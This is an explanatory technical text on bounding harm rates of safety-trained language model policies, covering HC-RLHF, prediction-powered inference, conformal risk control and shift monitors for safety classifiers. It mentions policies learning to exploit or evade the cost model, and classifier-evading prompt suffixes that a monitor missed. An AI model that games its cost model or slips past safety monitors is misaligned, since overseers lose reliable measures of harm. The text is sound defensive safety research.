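With $k=1.43$, the average upper value matches the true harm rate for both ensembles. Under a 5% limit, training would move the policy towards the low-disagreement responses. If the policy ended up producing only those, its upper value would be 4.4% and it would pass. Its true harm rate would be 3% with ensemble A but 8% with ensemble B. With ensemble B, pessimism would have removed a fifth of the policy's responses and lowered the harm rate by less than half a percentage point.

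### Choosing k from held-out labels

An engineer should therefore fit $k$ to groups of responses and not only to the overall average. Single labels are too noisy for this. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Collect responses from the current policy, have raters label them, and sort them into groups by topic, language and level of disagreement.
2. For each group $g$, compute the average prediction $m_g$, the average standard deviation $s_g$ and the share labelled harmful $h_g$.
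3. Compute the multiplier the group needs, $k_g=(h_g-m_g)/s_g$, and choose a $k$ that is large enough for, say, 90% of the groups.
4. Test that $k$ on groups that played no part in choosing it.

For ensemble A, the two groups need $k=0$ and $k=2$. Using $k=2$ for both gives upper values of 5% and 30%, which is slightly too strict for the first group and exactly right for the second. For ensemble B, the low-disagreement group needs $k=5$ and the high-disagreement group needs $k=0$. Using $k=5$ for both would give the high-disagreement group an upper value of 60%, although its true rate is 10%. Disagreement is therefore the wrong basis for a bonus in ensemble B, and recalibrating the mean by adding 5 points to the low-disagreement predictions would work much better.

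The labelled shares are uncertain. If 9 of a group's 300 responses are harmful, the share is 3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 5%, and a cautious engineer would use that limit in place of $h_g$. If we ignore this uncertainty and the groups are like random draws from one population, the largest $k_g$ among nine groups has a 90% probability of being large enough for a tenth. A group that appears because the policy has learned to exploit the cost model isn't such a draw, so the fit needs repeating on fresh responses after each round of training.

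A large enough $k$ makes almost any upper value safe, so the engineer also needs to check that the constraint isn't too strict. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use such a check for robots whose training data contain few or no violations. They ask a language model to write a deliberately strict cost function from a description of the safety rule. They accept the function only if it flags all the known unsafe samples (at most 100) and the share of safe samples it flags falls within a chosen range. If the function fails, they give the language model the results and ask it to try again.

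The same two checks would suit a pessimistic cost model for text, one using harmful responses and the other using harmless requests that sound dangerous. Even if the model flags all of 100 harmful responses, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3%, and that limit applies only to hazards like those in the sample.

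## How can a harm rate be bounded if the cost model is wrong?

A pessimistic constraint fails when the cost model's errors are larger than its estimated uncertainty. Engineers can add a statistical test of the finished policy that doesn't rely on that estimate. A test that uses the cost model's scores bounds only the average score, so bounding the rate of actual harm requires human labels on the policy's own outputs.

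### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a 2019 design for algorithms that limit the chance of returning an unsafe result. The user chooses a cost threshold $\tau$ and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. The method then has four steps:

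1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train the policy to maximize reward while keeping the mean cost plus $K$ standard deviations at or below $\tau$.
3. Freeze the policy, generate a response to each of the $m$ safety prompts, and score the responses with the cost model. From their mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, compute the upper limit of a t-test, $\bar C+t_{1-\delta,m-1}\,s/\sqrt m$.
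4. Return the policy if this limit is at or below $\tau$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the engineer can go back to the base model.

The published pseudocode compares the limit with zero and omits $\tau$, so as printed it is right only for $\tau=0$.

The margin in step 2 makes the policy more likely to pass step 4. Its multiplier is

$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,m-1}}{\sqrt m},$$

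where $B$ is the batch size. The factors 4 and 2 compensate for the many policies that training tries on the same prompts, some of which look safer than they are by luck. With $\delta=0.1$, batches of 128 responses and 4,000 safety prompts, $K$ is about 0.5.

This margin looks like the pessimism rules for ensembles, but its standard deviation measures how much one cost model's scores vary between responses, not whether those scores are right. The margin is also useful in training because it reduces how much the policy gains by making its safest answers even safer to offset dangerous ones. In the policy's training signal, a response with cost $C$ has a penalty proportional to $C+K(C-\bar C)^2/(2s)$, apart from a constant. With $K=0.5$, this penalty is lowest two standard deviations below the average cost and rises again below that point.

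Chittepu and colleagues tested the failure rate on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. They ran 30 trials, each on 1,000 training examples resampled from their data, and checked the resulting policies on a large held-out set. None of the 30 policies exceeded the threshold.

Thirty trials without a failure are barely enough to support the claimed 10% bound. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 4%, and the 95% upper limit on the rate is 9.5%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one.

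In a second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once with each method at each of five thresholds. They used 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test.

| Threshold on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF meets it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

This suggests that the margin matters when the threshold is strict, although Chittepu and colleagues caution that a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

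### What the guarantee covers

The theorem behind HC-RLHF bounds the probability that the policy's average *learned* cost exceeds the threshold. The bound accounts for random variation in which prompts were sampled for the safety set, but it assumes the cost model is correct.

Suppose the 4,000 safety responses have an average cost of −3 with a standard deviation of 5. The upper limit is then −2.9, and the policy passes at $\tau=0$. If the cost model scores every response 4 too low, the correct average is about +1 and the policy should fail. More safety prompts would shrink the 0.1 gap between the average and its upper limit, but they wouldn't correct the scoring error.

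This kind of error could occur in HC-RLHF because Chittepu and colleagues dropped Safe RLHF's classification terms, and rankings alone don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. In their experiments, they still count a cost above zero as harmful, but neither zero nor a threshold of −9 corresponds to a fixed probability of harm.

The failure rates and the threshold comparison were both measured with the cost model used in training. As a more independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared the Llama policies' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally harmless, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The difference in helpfulness was clearer, with HC-RLHF winning 55 comparisons and losing 30. These comparisons support HC-RLHF as a training method,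 but they don't measure how often its policy causes harm.

The t-test also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts unless a few rare responses have enormous costs. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, but it does need known limits $l$ and $u$ on the costs. It replaces the t-test's margin with $(u-l)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. For costs between −20 and 20 in the example above, the margin grows from 0.10 to 0.68.

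Finally, the guarantee requires that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the safety prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, or that once-rare harmful prompts may become common. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method from the group that has the same limitation. Without retraining the language model, the method scores candidate responses by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and it sets $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts. Its guarantee concerns the estimate of $\lambda$ and again assumes a fixed cost model.

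### Counting harmful outputs

An engineer could keep HC-RLHF's split and its cautious training but replace the final scores with human labels. The test then bounds the rate at which raters call the policy's outputs harmful, whatever is wrong with the cost model. If $k$ of $n$ random outputs are harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate $h$ at confidence $1-\delta$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj h^j(1-h)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

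The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer harmful outputs if the true rate is $h$. With $k=0$ the solution is $h=1-\delta^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. This gives the earlier figure of about 1% for 300 clean samples.

A sample of 300 is enough to prove a rate below 1% only if it contains no harm at all, and many good policies would fail that test. Suppose the limit is 1% and the policy's true rate is 0.5%:

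| Labels | Most harmful outputs allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | 3% |

An engineer who wants a policy at half the limit to pass reliably therefore needs about 3,000 labels.

The bound is valid for one policy, chosen before anyone labels the sample. Suppose an engineer tests 20 versions of a policy, each with a true harm rate of 1.5%, on 300 separate outputs each. Each version has a 1% chance of a clean sample, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets a clean sample is 19%. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 fixes this, but each version then needs about 600 clean labels. Adding labels until the limit looks good enough causes the same problem.

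The bound also applies to the average harm rate across all prompts. If a group of users sends 1% of the prompts, every answer they receive could be harmful while the overall harm rate is 1%. Bounding the harm rate for that group requires a separate sample of its prompts.

### Prediction-powered inference

Direct counting ignores the cost model, although even a biased model contains some information about which outputs are harmful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a few labels. For a harm rate, the procedure is to average the predicted probabilities on $N$ unlabelled outputs, then add the average residual on $n$ labelled ones:

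$$\hat h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(\tilde x_i,\tilde y_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_j-q(x_j,y_j)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability of harm, $h_j$ is the label (1 or 0), and the tildes mark unlabelled outputs. If the cost model underestimates harm by one percentage point on average, the residuals average one percentage point, which cancels the error. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any cost model. After policy optimization, the average residual estimates the shift error that the covariance formula describes, without any density ratios.

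The standard error combines the variation in the residuals with the variation in the predictions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{h-q}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{N}} .$$

Suppose the cost model predicts an average of 2% on 10,000 outputs. On 500 others, raters find 3.2% harmful where the model predicted 2%, so the average residual is +1.2 points. The estimate is 3.2%. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.16 and the predictions one of 0.05, the standard error is 0.72 points. The 95% upper limit is then

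$$3.2\%+1.645\times0.72\%\approx4.4\% .$$

A policy with a 4% limit would pass on the predictions alone but fail this test.

The same normal approximation applied to the 500 labels alone gives an upper limit of 4.5%, so the 10,000 predictions helped only about as much as 100 more labels would have. Even a perfectly calibrated model leaves a residual close to 1 for each harmful response to which it gives a low probability. Prediction-powered inference saves many labels only if the cost model sharply separates harmful from harmless responses.

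A poor model can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. If the predictions were unrelated to harm and had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 500 labels would give only as much precision as about 220 labels used alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that can prevent this by multiplying every prediction in both averages by a constant. The estimate stays unbiased for any constant fixed in advance. A well-chosen constant makes the variance no larger than with labels alone, since a constant of zero reduces the estimate to the share of labels marked harmful.

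The labelled and unlabelled outputs must be random samples from the same policy on the same mix of prompts. If raters see only the responses with the highest scores or the most disagreement, the labelled sample isn't random and the labels would need reweighting. The labelled items must also not have been used to train or recalibrate the cost model, because its residuals on such items tend to be too small.

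The normal approximation can set the upper limit too low when a sample contains few or no harmful outputs. Suppose the cost model predicts 0.1% for every output and none of 300 labelled outputs is harmful. Every residual is −0.1 percentage points, so the estimated harm rate is 0% with a standard error of zero. The exact binomial limit for the same labels is 1%. Even with 16 harmful outputs among 500, the exact limit is about 4.8%, compared with 4.5% from the approximation. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on the normal approximation.

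### Conformal risk control

When an engineer can block outputs after the policy generates them, the engineer must choose a cut-off for the cost score, above which the system replaces a response with a refusal. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to choose this cut-off from labelled data without assuming that the scores are calibrated.

Count a loss of 1 whenever a harmful response gets through and 0 otherwise. Making the cut-off stricter can only reduce this loss. If $k$ of $n$ labelled responses are harmful and would get through at a given cut-off, the rule is to choose the loosest cut-off for which

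$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the harm limit. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unlabelled response as harmful. With 999 labels and a limit of 1%, the rule allows at most nine harmful responses through. With fewer than 99 labels, it blocks everything.

Suppose someone also labelled the next response and chose the loosest cut-off that keeps the average loss over all $n+1$ responses at or below $\alpha$. The rule above is at least as strict as that cut-off, because it assigns the missing label the largest possible loss. If the $n+1$ responses are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new one is no more likely to cause a loss than any of the others, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds even if the cost model is bad, but the system then blocks more harmless responses.

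The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so it is weaker than the binomial bound. With nine harmful responses let through among 999, the true rate averages about 1% over repeated samples but exceeds 1% in nearly half of them. The binomial bound's 95% upper limit for the same count is 1.6%. In one experiment in *Conformal Risk Control*, the target was to miss at most 10% of the pixels that showed a polyp, an abnormal growth in the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

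*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the approach to CVaR, but the method still requires exchangeability and a loss that moves in one direction as the cut-off tightens. Policy optimization breaks exchangeability because the new policy's responses are not interchangeable with the labelled ones. In the two-kinds example, where every response scores 5%, the rule would let everything through with a limit of 6% and enough labels. Training doesn't change the scores, so the rule would still let everything through even when 26% of the responses are harmful.

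### Limiting the policy itself

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use labels from a safe reference policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. They cap the density ratio at a level $\beta$:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big\{\pi(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big\}.$$

A very small $\beta$ recovers the reference policy $\pi_0$, and a very large one leaves the new policy $\pi$ unchanged. In the two-kinds example, the capped policy has a harm rate of 8% with $\beta=0.5$, 12% with $\beta=1$ and 26% with $\beta=8$.

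The method starts with the smallest $\beta$ and works upward. At each level, it reweights the reference policy's labelled outputs to represent the capped policy, adds an allowance for an unseen harmful output, and stops before the estimated harm rate exceeds the limit. It searches in this order because an engineer who estimated the risk of many policies and chose the least restricted one that looked safe would tend to choose one whose risk had been underestimated. The method relies on labels, so it doesn't need the cost model's predictions.

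Its guarantee has an extra error term that grows if replacing one labelled example changes $\beta$ much. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. The method also requires computable response probabilities, a stable mix of prompts and a reference policy that already meets the limit.

Prinster and colleagues tested it on a small language model that proposed sequences for a synthetic version of molecular design. The constraint was that sequences had to be feasible, which didn't require human judgement. Without the cap, over 80% of the proposals became infeasible. The cap kept this rate under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs because fewer trials were wasted. Long responses from a heavily optimized chatbot would probably have far more extreme density ratios, so a safe $\beta$ might undo most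 of what training had changed.

### Detecting a shift after deployment

All of these bounds can become invalid when users start sending different prompts. Labels usually arrive too late for quick detection, so a monitor can track the classifier's scores instead. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested such a monitor with Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers.

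The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 10% of the reference scores are above 0.5 but 40% of the latest ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3. Leong ran the monitor on streams of harmless prompts to learn how large the statistic gets by chance, and set the alarm threshold near the top of that range.

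Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. In 86.8% of 800 tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. False-alarm rates on unchanged streams ranged from 2% to 9.5%, but rose 5.4-fold on more varied harmless traffic until Leong reset the threshold.

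These results are for a large, sudden change from harmless to mostly harmful prompts. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up a constant share of traffic, the same statistic detected 80% of cases only when that share reached 20%. A method that accumulates small deviations over time detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. Under a policy with a 1% harm limit, failing to detect either share would be unacceptable.

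A monitor of this kind can also miss the errors that matter most for a cost model. Leong tested 22 prompts with endings optimized to make one classifier score them as safe. That classifier's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. In the two-kinds example, the scores would not change. Leong also describes a monitor that compares the network's internal features, which can change even when the scores don't. Leong tested this monitor on only part of the data.

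After an alarm, the system reweights the old labeled prompts to resemble the new ones. This is meant to restore a conformal guarantee that sets of possible labels contain the right one 90% of the time. On paraphrased prompts, the rate fell from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard 3, and reweighting raised it by only 1.5 points. The network's features separated the old prompts perfectly from the new ones, so every old prompt got the same minimum weight. Reducing the features to 32 dimensions raised the rate on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%, but Leong did not repeat this on the other shifts. The original labels were all "harmless" and the later ones all "harmful", so these figures also reflect a change in the mix of labels. It is therefore better to respond to an alarm by collecting new labels than by using the old ones to update the bound.

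### Errors in the human labels

Every bound based on labels limits the rate at which raters *call* outputs harmful. The earlier correction for mislabelling turns a bound $U$ on that rate into a bound of $(U-a)/(1-a-b)$ on the true rate, where $a$ is the raters' false-alarm rate and $b$ is their miss rate. False alarms make the uncorrected bound higher than necessary, and misses make it too low. If raters raise no false alarms but miss 20% of harmful outputs, the 1% bound from 300 clean samples becomes 1.25%, and the 4.4% bound from the prediction-powered example becomes 5.5%. Conformal cut-offs have the same problem, because a harmful response that raters miss never counts as a loss.

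The miss rate is uncertain too. Suppose raters catch 80 of 100 responses that experts identified as harmful. The 95% lower limit on their catch rate is about 72%, which raises the 1% bound to about 1.4%. Because either limit could be wrong, the combined bound is only guaranteed to hold with 90% confidence. The bound also assumes that the 100 test responses are as easy to judge as the policy's own harmful outputs. If the policy has learned to write dangerous steps in a way the cost model misses, raters may miss them too, and the true miss rate would then be higher than the test estimate.

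The definition of harm can matter more than sampling error. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 (15.3%) as harmful and the other marked 103 (9.8%). A one-sided 95% upper limit based on the second person's labels would be about 11.4%, well below the first person's rate. Judging more responses would narrow the interval around each rate but wouldn't remove the difference between them. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to decide whose judgement it refers to, and use the same kind of rater for the final test.
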